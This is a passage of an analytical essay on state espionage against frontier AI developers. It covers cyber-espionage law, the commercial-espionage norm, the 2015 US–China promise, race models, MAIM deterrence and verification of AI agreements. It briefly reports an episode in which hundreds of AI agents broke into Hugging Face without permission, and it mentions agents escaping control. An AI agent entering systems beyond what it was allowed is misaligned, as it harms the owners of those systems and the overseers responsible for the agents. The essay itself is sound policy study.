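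His reading has real support. The African Union speaks for 55 states, and China has argued that no state should engage in cyber espionage, including the theft of "important data". China is widely thought to do this itself, but the International Court of Justice held in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that breaking a rule does not weaken it unless the offender claims a right to act as it did. China did not claim such a right when it denied breaking into the US government's personnel office, where hackers took the records of more than 21 million people, nor did Russia when it denied hacking the software company SolarWinds.

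That reasoning fails for Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have said openly that they see no such rule. Terry also relies on the principle that custom must take account of the states "specially affected", and names France, Iran, China and Russia among the major cyber powers that support his view. The United States is at least as affected, and most of the leading developers are there. If it accepted the rule, it would also concede that its own agencies break the law whenever they hack Chinese AI companies. The CIA's deputy director said in September that such companies were among his agency's targets. For now, a government that wants to copy a model's weights can find respectable lawyers who will advise that doing so is legal.

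### The American rule against spying for business

States have also promised not to spy to enrich their own companies. This claimed rule, called the commercial-espionage norm, still lets them spy for their security. Rascoff's *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms* (2016) traces it to the Nixon administration, when a presidential advisory board asked whether American intelligence should help Detroit's carmakers compete with Japanese ones. The board thought the companies needed help but that the government shouldn't provide it. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, wanted to reverse this but backed down when his senior staff protested. The question came up again after the Cold War, when the agencies needed new work, and successive administrations also decided against spying for companies.

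For decades, the American ban on spying to give American companies a competitive advantage was only a policy. It first appeared in a public document with legal force in January 2014, when President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA. The directive allows American agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its partners and allies. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence (the interception and hacking of communications) repeated the restriction.

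The exceptions are broad. Agencies may warn a company that foreign spies are targeting it, and may look for bribery, sanctions violations or foreign government involvement in business deals. They may spy on another country's trade negotiators to help their own. In Rascoff's reading, an agency may even give a company intelligence that makes it money, as long as the stated purpose is national security. Nobody outside the government can check whether the agencies comply.

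Officials often defend the norm by asking which companies they would help if they dropped it. Rascoff answers that some industries have only one American firm, including the industry in the standard example, where Boeing competes with Airbus. Jack Goldsmith, a legal scholar, attributes the norm to self-interest, since American companies have more to lose from the theft of secrets than to gain from it. That explanation fits AI well while American developers lead, and it implies that the commitment would weaken if they fell behind. Rascoff doubts that self-interest fully explains the norm, because other rich countries with plenty to lose did not adopt it. He gives more weight to the CIA's professional culture and its wish to avoid becoming subordinate to industry.

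For a long time, few other countries followed the norm. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, said the United States was "nearly alone in the world" in following it. Michael Hayden, another former CIA head, counted four other countries that did, presumably Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### The 2015 understanding and its effect

In September 2015 Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. China made a similar commitment to Britain in October. In November the leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same rule, which had begun as American policy.

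These are political commitments, not treaties, so a breach would not by itself justify countermeasures. They also cover only theft by computer, so a state that bribes an engineer, or questions one who is visiting home, has not broken the promise as Obama and Xi worded it.

James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, doubted from the start that China would comply. In November 2015 the government's top counterintelligence officer said that nothing had changed.

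The best-known count comes from a June 2016 report by FireEye, an American security company. It covered 262 break-ins by 72 groups that the company believed to be based in China. Of these break-ins, 182 were at organisations in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

The fall was large, but the understanding cannot have started it. FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, over a year before Obama and Xi met, and offered other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over their hackers. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in embarrassing detail, and the United States had begun to indict hackers and threaten sanctions. Rascoff adds that China's growing technology companies had more secrets of their own to protect, and that its intelligence agencies were becoming more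 professional.

FireEye's figures are also a poor test of compliance. The company could count only the break-ins it detected, and it thought that the remaining hackers had become more focused and calculating. If they had also become harder to detect, part of the apparent decline came from break-ins that FireEye missed. The promise covered only theft for commercial purposes, and a break-in alone does not show why it was done. A fall in Chinese spying on weapons makers would have lowered the count even if commercial theft had not changed. FireEye also saw 13 China-based groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

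If the agreement restrained China, it did not do so for long. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Britain joined the United States in calling the campaign a breach of China's promises. China denied the accusations.

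The understanding most plausibly helped prolong a decline that had already begun, at a time when Beijing feared sanctions and had its own reasons to rein in its hackers. There is little evidence that the promise alone restrained anyone.

### Does the norm protect AI developers?

There is a simple argument that the G20 norm against commercial cyber-espionage covers theft from AI developers. G20 members, including China and the United States, have promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help their companies. A frontier developer's weights and methods are trade secrets, and a state that copied them would be doing so to help its own AI companies, so it would break its promise. *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, an article in an Australian security think tank's publication, The Strategist, relies on this reasoning when it asks governments to uphold the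 norm and make clear that AI is not exempt.

The promise presumably still exists, since neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly renounced it and a government that complains of theft can still quote it. After 2018, though, developers have no good reason to expect it to be kept simply because it was made.

Weights and training methods are trade secrets. The wording also covers other "confidential business information", which would include unpublished test results and release plans. Distillation fits less well because, as The Strategist points out, it reproduces a model's behaviour without copying the code or weights, which makes it hard to describe as theft under existing intellectual property rules.

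The claim about motive is the weak step because it depends on separating commercial spying from spying for security, which is difficult even in cases that look simple.

According to French and American press reports, France's foreign intelligence service placed agents in the European offices of IBM and other American companies in the 1980s and passed what they learned to Compagnie des Machines Bull, a state-owned computer maker. Pierre Marion, who ran the service in the early 1980s, later said on American television that he had set up a unit to collect foreign companies' secrets. The norm is meant to stop spy agencies from taking foreign companies' secrets and giving them to domestic competitors.

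Yet France could have described even this as a matter of security. It began building a national computer industry in the 1960s, after the United States blocked the sale of a powerful computer to the French nuclear weapons programme. That experience gave France reason to see a weak computer maker as a military problem. China could make the same argument about its AI companies today, since the United States restricts its access to advanced chips.

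Rascoff says that the French do not try to hide economic espionage, and cites a 2013 cabinet statement in favour of *intelligence économique* to benefit companies. The statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *intelligence économique* usually means lawful business research.

In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to understand its products well enough to spy on the foreign customers who bought them. Der Spiegel reported that the agency had obtained employees' emails and the source code of some products. The White House invoked the norm in reply, saying that the United States does not pass intelligence to American companies to make them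 more competitive.

If that is true, the operation complied with the norm as Washington defines it. But a foreign agency had taken source code from Huawei, which competes with American firms such as Cisco, and Huawei had no way to check whether the agency had passed it on. The norm restricts what a state may do with a company's secrets, or at most its reason for wanting them, but does not require the state to leave them alone.

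Weights are even harder to classify. An intelligence service could use a copied model to find flaws in foreign software, which is plainly a security purpose. A Chinese or American competitor could use the same file to study how the model works or to train its own. The service could use the model for security and then let a competitor have it, and the theft would look no different. To show a breach of the norm, the victim would need evidence that a company had received the weights. The stolen model's peculiarities might appear in a competitor's product, but distillation could also explain that.

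American policy has made this problem worse. Washington has justified export controls on model weights by saying that the weights are vital to national security. That helps it argue that stealing them is a serious injury, but it also supports a thief who says he took them for security reasons. Hayden called the theft of the personnel records "honorable espionage work" and thought any agency would do the same if it could. The Chinese officers who copied an American model for their own cyber operations could defend their actions in the same way.

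Kurosaki thinks weights differ from personnel records because a state that loses them "loses the capability, not merely the knowledge of it". But a developer whose weights are copied still has its model. It has lost the competitive advantage of being the only one to have it, which is the kind of advantage the norm is supposed to protect. The difficulty is that among AI developers, competitive and military advantage are now often the same thing.

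The norm clearly forbids only a narrow kind of operation, in which a state hacks a developer to supply a company with stolen information and leaves evidence that it did so. A competent intelligence service would claim a security purpose, and that claim would often be true.

### Microsoft's proposal to spare technology companies

A norm could depend only on who the target is. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", in which governments would promise not to target technology companies, other private firms or critical infrastructure. He also wanted governments to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling or exploiting them.

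Such a rule would have put Huawei off limits to the NSA whatever the agency's motives, and it would cover AI developers without any argument about what weights are for. Developers now hold lists of undisclosed vulnerabilities, and the duty to report flaws would also make these less useful to a thief, who could not lawfully keep the flaws secret.

States did not adopt Microsoft president Brad Smith's 2017 proposal that they promise not to target technology companies. These companies hold the communications and data of people whom intelligence agencies want to watch, so the agencies would have lost some of their best sources. Smith also compared the industry to a neutral Switzerland, but that comparison fits AI developers poorly now that several of them sell to defence ministries. Governments have agreed to spare a much smaller group, the emergency teams that respond to computer attacks.

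### The 2026 US–China dialogue

Xi and President Trump had an opportunity to renew the 2015 promise in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

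Officials have not added the subject since, either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

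The incident channel may apply indirectly to break-ins. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects that one reason to use it would be an AI agent entering computers in the other country without permission. This could help prevent a crisis over a real accident, such as the July episode in which hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But a government whose hackers had used an AI agent to enter a developer's servers could also falsely report a malfunction, and the victim would have to prove that someone had ordered the break-in.

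The US-China AI talks are also a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value them for what the US can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity. Comparing test methods will show each government something about what the other's models can do, and the announcements don't limit who may use that information or for what purpose.

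## The case for tolerating some spying

International law leaves states free to do most of the spying that AI developers fear, and a complete ban might make the world more dangerous. The argument for tolerating some spying is that a government that cannot see a rival's AI programme assumes the worst, and either races to keep up or attacks before it is too late. Good intelligence can show that the rival is further behind, or more careful, than the government feared, and a ban that stopped both sides from spying would remove that reassurance.

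The argument assumes that governments have exaggerated fears when they lack information, that spying corrects those fears, and that they behave more cautiously once they know the truth. History only partly supports each assumption.

### What governments do in the dark

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is good evidence for the argument. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 better intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with 40 in the United States. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the rush to bad information.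 But the United States kept building even after the estimate was corrected, and had over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The development of the first atomic bomb followed a similar course. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the United States tested its bomb two months after Germany surrendered, by which time the programme had other reasons to continue.

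Governments with poor intelligence can also underestimate a rival's progress. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to cut off nuclear fuel, but neither it nor South Africa's rivals knew how far the programme had got, and nobody started an arms race. American officials similarly underestimated the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior people from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Jason Ross Arnold recounts this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

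Intelligence calms a government only when the news is good, and a spy who corrected a mistake of this kind would raise the alarm. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik did that in 1957. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme, but he changed his mind after the launch, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit within four months.

A rival has more reason to fake reassuring intelligence than any other kind. Arnold expects a state afraid of sabotage to spread false information that makes its AI programme look less advanced. A government that knows this will be slow to believe a reassuring report, however its spies obtained it.

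### Watching from outside

In the SALT I agreements of 1972, which restricted nuclear missiles and missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other spy within limits. Each side could check the other's compliance by "national technical means", which covered satellites, radar and other equipment that a state could operate from outside the other country. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or defeat it by deliberate concealment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that arms control treaties up to New START, signed in 2010, authorised such monitoring and banned interference with it.

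This is the closest precedent for tolerated spying, but it is narrow. It didn't protect an agent inside a missile factory, and both governments went on jailing the agents they caught. Missile silos are also hard to hide, so satellites could check the limits the treaties set, and a photograph of a silo doesn't help anyone build a missile.

No treaty limits AI development, so a state watching a rival has no agreed limit to check it against. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what it is computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state acting alone can learn the broad shape of a rival's programme, such as its investment in chips and electricity, but cannot reliably learn the details of its computations. Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind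 the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. He considers that amount of hardware effectively undetectable.

A direct equivalent of national technical means for AI would therefore protect photographing sites by satellite, estimating power use, tracking chip purchases and testing public models. States can already do all of this, and developers hardly complain. To learn what a rival is training, and how carefully, an intelligence service usually needs an insider or a break-in, methods that the missile treaties never protected.

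### Deterrence that depends on spies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the most ambitious case for watching rivals closely. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They expect states to compete for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to get there alone, because success might let that state dominate all the others. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. The sabotage could begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres.

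Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, they threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so the threat works only if they can tell when the project has become dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names one threshold that would justify sabotage: a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. From outside, a data centre doing that looks much like one serving customers. States therefore need inside information to tell whether a rival has crossed the threshold, so MAIM requires a good deal of spying.

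Arnold doubts that spies can provide reliable evidence of a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are easy to count but may be a poor measure of progress, which can also come from better algorithms. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States could mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it, and China might well retaliate. A state could also miss a new design and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than an agency could confirm it, and that the work is spread over many companies and sites. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, waiting for better evidence begins to look riskier than acting.

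Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They think most projections leave months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They argue that an opaque and heavily protected race would make panic more likely.

MAIM's proponents are right that it did not create the problem. Whether it makes things worse depends on what states would do without it. If they would sabotage each other anyway, agreed thresholds and better intelligence could prevent some mistakes. But if they would otherwise only compete, a policy of sabotage could lead a state to attack because of an intelligence error. There is no good evidence either way, since no state has publicly carried out such an attack on a rival's frontier project.

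Close observation also does less to reassure under MAIM than the general argument for spying suggests, because a description of a rival's data centres can also be used to choose targets. A developer that finds an intruder in its servers can't tell whether the intruder is there to observe or to prepare an attack, so it has good reason to shut the intruder out. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but weak security also lets in criminals and thieves who want the model weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if strong security made projects very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would rest on threats of missile strikes, which would be far less stable.

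### When knowing makes the race worse

The argument for spying also assumes that states will behave more safely if they know how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which this knowledge often leads to less safe behavior.

In the model, rival teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

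Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B a capability of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level at half that capability. Team A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.

Now suppose that spies tell each team the other's capability. Team A's best choice is a safety level equal to its lead, 0.5, which gives it a score of 1. Team B could match that score only by choosing zero safety, which isn't worthwhile because its AI would then be certain to cause a disaster. Team A still wins, but because it knows how close its rival is, it chooses less safety, and the risk of disaster doubles to 50%. If Team B's capability had been only 0.2, the same knowledge would have let Team A choose full safety, cutting the risk from 25% to zero.

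Averaging over every pair of capabilities the two teams might have, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Each team knows only its own capability | Each team knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge raises the risk in the first two cases and lowers it in the third, where capability varies less and teams gain relatively more by cutting corners. Enmity matters more than knowledge in the first two cases, and spying can increase enmity when it is exposed. In 1946 the discovery that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have hurt the chances of putting nuclear weapons under international control.

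Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the higher score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. Their two-state model includes a number called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95% of the time. Nobody can measure decisiveness for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify.

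The result is still awkward for MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that a modest lead could turn into total dominance once AI takes over AI research. In the race models, this is when rivals are most likely to be safer not knowing each other's position.

Those who would tolerate some spying could fairly answer that the models leave out most of what governments do. A state in these models can respond to bad news only by changing its own safety level. It can't threaten, negotiate or ask for an inspection. The models also assume that both sides have perfect knowledge, while a real spy may give one side a partial and possibly false picture. The models do show that telling rivals the truth about each other can be dangerous, even if nobody steals anything, but they don't show that spying on AI developers is harmful on balance.

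### Observing a programme and taking what it has made

An intelligence service might want to know how large a rival's AI programme is, what it is for and how carefully the rival tests its models. Or it might want the capability itself, such as the weights, the training methods or the list of undisclosed software flaws. The case for tolerating spying supports only the first kind of collection, because a state doesn't need a copy of a model to be reassured about it.

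Theft can also make a race closer. In the example above, suppose both teams know each other's capability and stolen methods raise Team B from 1 to 1.4. Team A's lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety level falls with it, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. But the effect of narrowing a gap may depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, which is another reason to fear theft. Between bitter enemies, however, a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the work. In that case, a theft that narrowed the gap could make both sides safer.

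The Soviet theft of American bomb secrets shows what can happen when a state steals a capability. Spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material, and two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he accepts that it removed much uncertainty. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to one in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. If spying gave him the bomb even slightly sooner, it may have helped cause the Korean War.

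The same history shows how hard it is to separate facts about a programme from the means of copying it. Ted Hall, a young physicist on the American bomb project, later claimed that he had set out only to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, but he passed on technical information, including methods of separating uranium. In August 1945 the American government published an official history, the Smyth Report, partly to establish what people could discuss openly. Soviet engineers used it as a primer, because its description of the size of the effort and some of the methods showed them which problems they had to solve.

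AI developers face the same difficulty with their methods. Toner points out that a training secret may fit into a single sentence, so a spy who asks only how a project is going could come away with the developer's most valuable asset. Weights are easier to separate, because a spy reading a safety report would not copy so large a file by accident.

### Could a norm permit one and forbid the other?

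Hendrycks and his co-authors put spying on the lowest rung of their escalation ladder, below any kind of sabotage. But Arnold sees only a "fine line" between spying to monitor a rival and spying to steal its secrets and win. From the victim's side he is mostly right, since the same break-in could serve either purpose. A norm based on the intruder's intent would fail because the thief can always claim a better motive, which is also why the norm against commercial espionage often fails.

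A workable norm would have to specify which targets and methods it covers. States could promise not to copy the weights of another country's unreleased models for any purpose, not to use safety testers or inspectors as spies, and not to interfere with satellites and other outside monitoring. A developer that found its weights in a rival's possession could show a breach without proving the motive, but it would still have to prove who took them. Training methods would remain largely unprotected, because a rule against learning them would be almost impossible to check.

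China would lose more than the United States from such a promise. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their models, so the United States would give up little by agreeing not to steal them. China would give up a possible shortcut to models that American companies keep secret, so it would probably want something in return, such as a reliable way to learn what those models can do.

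### Checking without copying

If states had agreements that let them verify facts about each other's programmes, they would have less reason to spy for reassurance. The obstacle is what Harack and colleagues call the transparency–security tradeoff, meaning that the openness that proves a state is keeping its promises may also make it less secure. For example, an inspector who can confirm how a developer trained a model may learn how to train one like it.

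Arms control agreements have partly addressed this problem. The Open Skies Treaty let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. To protect itself, the observed state could inspect the aircraft before take-off to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty, so good technical safeguards were evidently not enough to keep them in it when relations worsened.

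For AI, the aim is to let inspectors check whether a developer is complying without seeing its sensitive material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that both sides trust, where a verifier could rerun part of a declared computation to check the developer's claims. Specially protected chips could test a model using only code that both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Each side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI reviewer or fooled it.

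Most technical methods for verifying AI agreements are not ready. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence as one of six ways to check compliance. Its great advantage is that a state may not need the other side's permission, but it is more adversarial than the alternatives and its findings are harder for third parties to confirm. A government that caught a rival cheating might have to choose between exposing its source and asking other countries to take its word.

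Until verification technology improves, states that want to know about each other's AI programmes will rely heavily on their intelligence services, and there is a reasonable case for tolerating spying done from outside the developers. The case is much weaker for spying through people the developers have let in, such as safety testers and inspectors. A government that does this may gain some reassurance once, but it gives every developer a reason to refuse the next visit, and those visits are the best prospect of learning the same facts without spying.

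## Reputational cost to a state

Reputational cost is what a state loses when others learn what it did and trust it less. For example, a developer that catches a government's testers spying may refuse them a second visit. Retaliation, such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions, is a separate consequence, because a victim can retaliate without thinking any worse of the offender than before. According to Thompson's summary of his 2008 book, the American law professor Andrew Guzman treats the fear of punishment and the need to look trustworthy to future partners as separate reasons for a state to keep its word. Retaliation comes mainly from the victim, but a loss of trust can spread to any government or company that hears what happened. Concern for its reputation could therefore, in principle, restrain a state that has nothing to fear from the victim.

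### How exposure turns into a loss

Espionage imposes a reputational cost on a state only if five steps occur in turn, and any of them can fail. Someone must detect the operation, and someone must credibly establish who was behind it. The news must reach an audience that cares. That audience must then expect worse of the state than it did before, and it must withhold something the state wanted.

Reputational cost depends on detection, which can be hard because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Victims who do notice often keep quiet. Chris Taylor studied 174 exposed operations for the Belfer Center's *Bilateral Consequences of Compromised Intelligence Operations, 1985-2020* (2025), and he warns that governments very often settle such matters privately or ignore them. Authoritarian governments are especially reluctant to admit that anyone has spied on them.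 An AI company trying to raise money also has reasons to say nothing.

Attribution has to be convincing as well as correct. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* describes two survey experiments on how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack. Respondents reacted in similar ways when independent observers endorsed a claim, but Democrats appeared to answer strategically when the experiment linked the claim to retribution. A government that wants others to believe its accusation would probably benefit from having an outside body confirm it.

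The people who know about an operation may also prefer not to react. In 2004 Chinese intelligence pressured a Japanese code clerk in Shanghai, who killed himself. According to the Belfer Center study, the Japanese government ignored the matter until the Japanese press reported it and the government felt compelled to act.

Espionage differs most from other misconduct at the fourth step, the change in expectations. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, describes a state's reputation as other states' estimate of how it will behave, which they revise when it surprises them. If they all expect a breach, they learn nothing new from it and the offender's reputation doesn't suffer. His example is a government that neglects an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its officials.

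Most governments likewise assume that capable foreign governments spy on them, and many do the same in return. After Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, the former French foreign minister Bernard Kouchner said that the French eavesdropped too and were jealous of America's means. People who think this way may be angry when they learn of an operation, but they have little reason to change their expectations. A particular method can still surprise them. A developer may assume that foreign agencies try to hack its servers and yet believe that the safety testers it has invited in are honest. If one of the testers turned out to be collecting for an intelligence service, the developer would have reason to change its expectations.

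An audience that trusts a state less may still need its cooperation. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, points out that excluding a country from future environmental agreements because it missed its emissions targets would be worse for the environment than the original breach. The other members might do better to offer the country aid or easier terms. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would have the same difficulty, because it would most need the membership of the states best able to abuse its inspections.

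### When the expected loss is large enough

A simple condition brings these steps together. Let p be the probability that someone detects an operation, and q the probability that someone credibly attributes it once it has been detected. L is what the state then loses through lower trust, and V is the value of the secret, measured in the same units. Reputational cost deters the state when:

p × q × L ≥ V

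L covers the last three steps, and it is small if the audience doesn't care, isn't surprised, or has nothing it is willing to withhold.

In an illustrative case, p is 0.3, q is 0.5 and the secret is worth 100 to the state. The state then has a 15% chance of public blame. If L, the loss from that blame, is 200, the expected loss is 30 and the state goes ahead. If L is 800, because others would withdraw access that the state values, the expected loss is 120 and the state holds back. The expected loss exceeds the secret's value once L is above about 667.

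Better detection and attribution have a limited effect when L is small. If L is 200, certain attribution would raise the expected loss only to 60, while certain detection would raise it to 100, just enough to deter.

Prior expectations can explain why the same act has an L of 200 for one state and 800 for another. Suppose each state has access worth 1,000 to it, and others cut that access in proportion to the fall in their trust. They already think it 75% likely that the first state would abuse its access, and exposure raises this to 95%, so the first state loses 20% of its access, or 200. They think it only 15% likely that the second state would do so, and exposure raises this to 95% too, so the second state loses 80%, or 800.

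The condition omits several factors, including when the loss arrives and who bears it. A loss that arrives years later may fall on a different government. If ministers count only a quarter of it because they expect to be out of office, an L of 800 becomes 200 and no longer deters them. The people who decide may also not bear the loss themselves. An intelligence service gets the secret, while a ministry of science or a safety institute may lose access when others withdraw it.

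A state that would refrain from a single operation can still have reason to run a campaign. Ten separate operations, each with a 15% chance of public blame, give the state about an 80% chance of at least one exposure. If the first exposure causes a loss of 800 and later ones cause no further loss, because the trust has already gone, the expected loss from all ten is about 643, which is less than their combined value of 1,000.

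A state also gains less from restraint if others would accuse it anyway. V is only a guess until the spies have examined what they took, which might be an outdated training method or a decoy. A fuller calculation would include arrests, sanctions and lost agents, though these aren't reputational. The reputational harm may also go beyond lost access. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* criticizes scholars for usually counting only exclusion from future treaties, and proposes that violating international law can also lead other states to see the offender as a security threat.

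### One reputation or several

How large L can get depends partly on how far distrust spreads, which scholars of international law disagree about. Guzman wrote his essay against Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who had argued that international law has little independent effect on what states do. In Guzman's view, a state with a good reputation can get more in exchange for its promises because other states find them credible. They expect it to keep a promise as long as the burden of doing so is no more than some amount X, but they expect a state with a bad reputation to keep one only up to a lower amount, Y.

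Suppose, using invented figures, that observers expect a trusted state to keep a promise when this means giving up a benefit of 50 or less, and a distrusted state when it means giving up 20 or less. If keeping the promise means giving up 30, a trusted state that breaks it loses reputation, and a distrusted state that keeps it gains some. If it means giving up 90, observers expect both states to break the promise, and neither's reputation changes when they do. A frontier developer's secrets could easily be worth more to a state than even a trusted state is expected to give up. Guzman accepts that such incentives lead states to break the law more often in national security than in trade, and claims only that reputation gives a state some extra reason to comply.

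Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, reject the idea that a state has a single reputation. They give the example of a householder who hires a neighbour's teenage son to build a website and finds that he can't program. If she has known him for years and he has always been reliable, she will still let him look after the house, but she won't let him teach her daughter programming. She might conclude that he was generally untrustworthy only if he had just moved into the area.

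Downs and Jones argue that states should likewise draw narrow conclusions from a broken agreement. In their view, a breach gives other states reason to expect further breaches only of agreements that the offender values no more than the one it broke, and only where the burden of complying rises and falls for similar reasons in both. Other states therefore learn little about whether a state will keep the agreements it prizes when it cheats on a minor one.

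On this theory, a government that used a safety test to spy on an AI developer would damage its chances of testing other developers' models, and perhaps of inspecting their data centres. Its trade agreements and military alliances would be at little risk. However, Guzman replies to Downs and Jones that separate reputations strengthen the incentive to comply in the areas a state cares about most, because good conduct elsewhere can't make up for a breach there. A government that badly wanted to keep testing frontier models would therefore have a lot to lose.

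Guzman, like Downs and Jones, mostly discusses legal commitments, and ordinary espionage usually breaks none that the spying state acknowledges. A state damages its reputation for keeping promises if it signs a testing agreement and then breaks the terms, but not if it enters a company's servers when it never promised to stay out of them. The theory therefore applies better to misuse of access than to hacking.

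Brewster doubts that distrust spreads in any predictable way. In his 2008 book, Guzman compared a breach to a stone dropped in a lake, with ripples that weaken as they travel. Brewster responds that a breach in one area can even raise expectations of compliance in another. For example, others might expect a newly elected Green government to ignore a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, but to keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did.

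Her larger objection is that a reputation may belong to the state, but its decisions are made by a government, which will usually care less about the distant future. A new government can repair the damage fairly easily if others blame its predecessor, but if they blame something permanent about the state, no government can do much to change their view or has much reason to try. Espionage is often the second case, because people expect intelligence services to spy no matter who wins the election.

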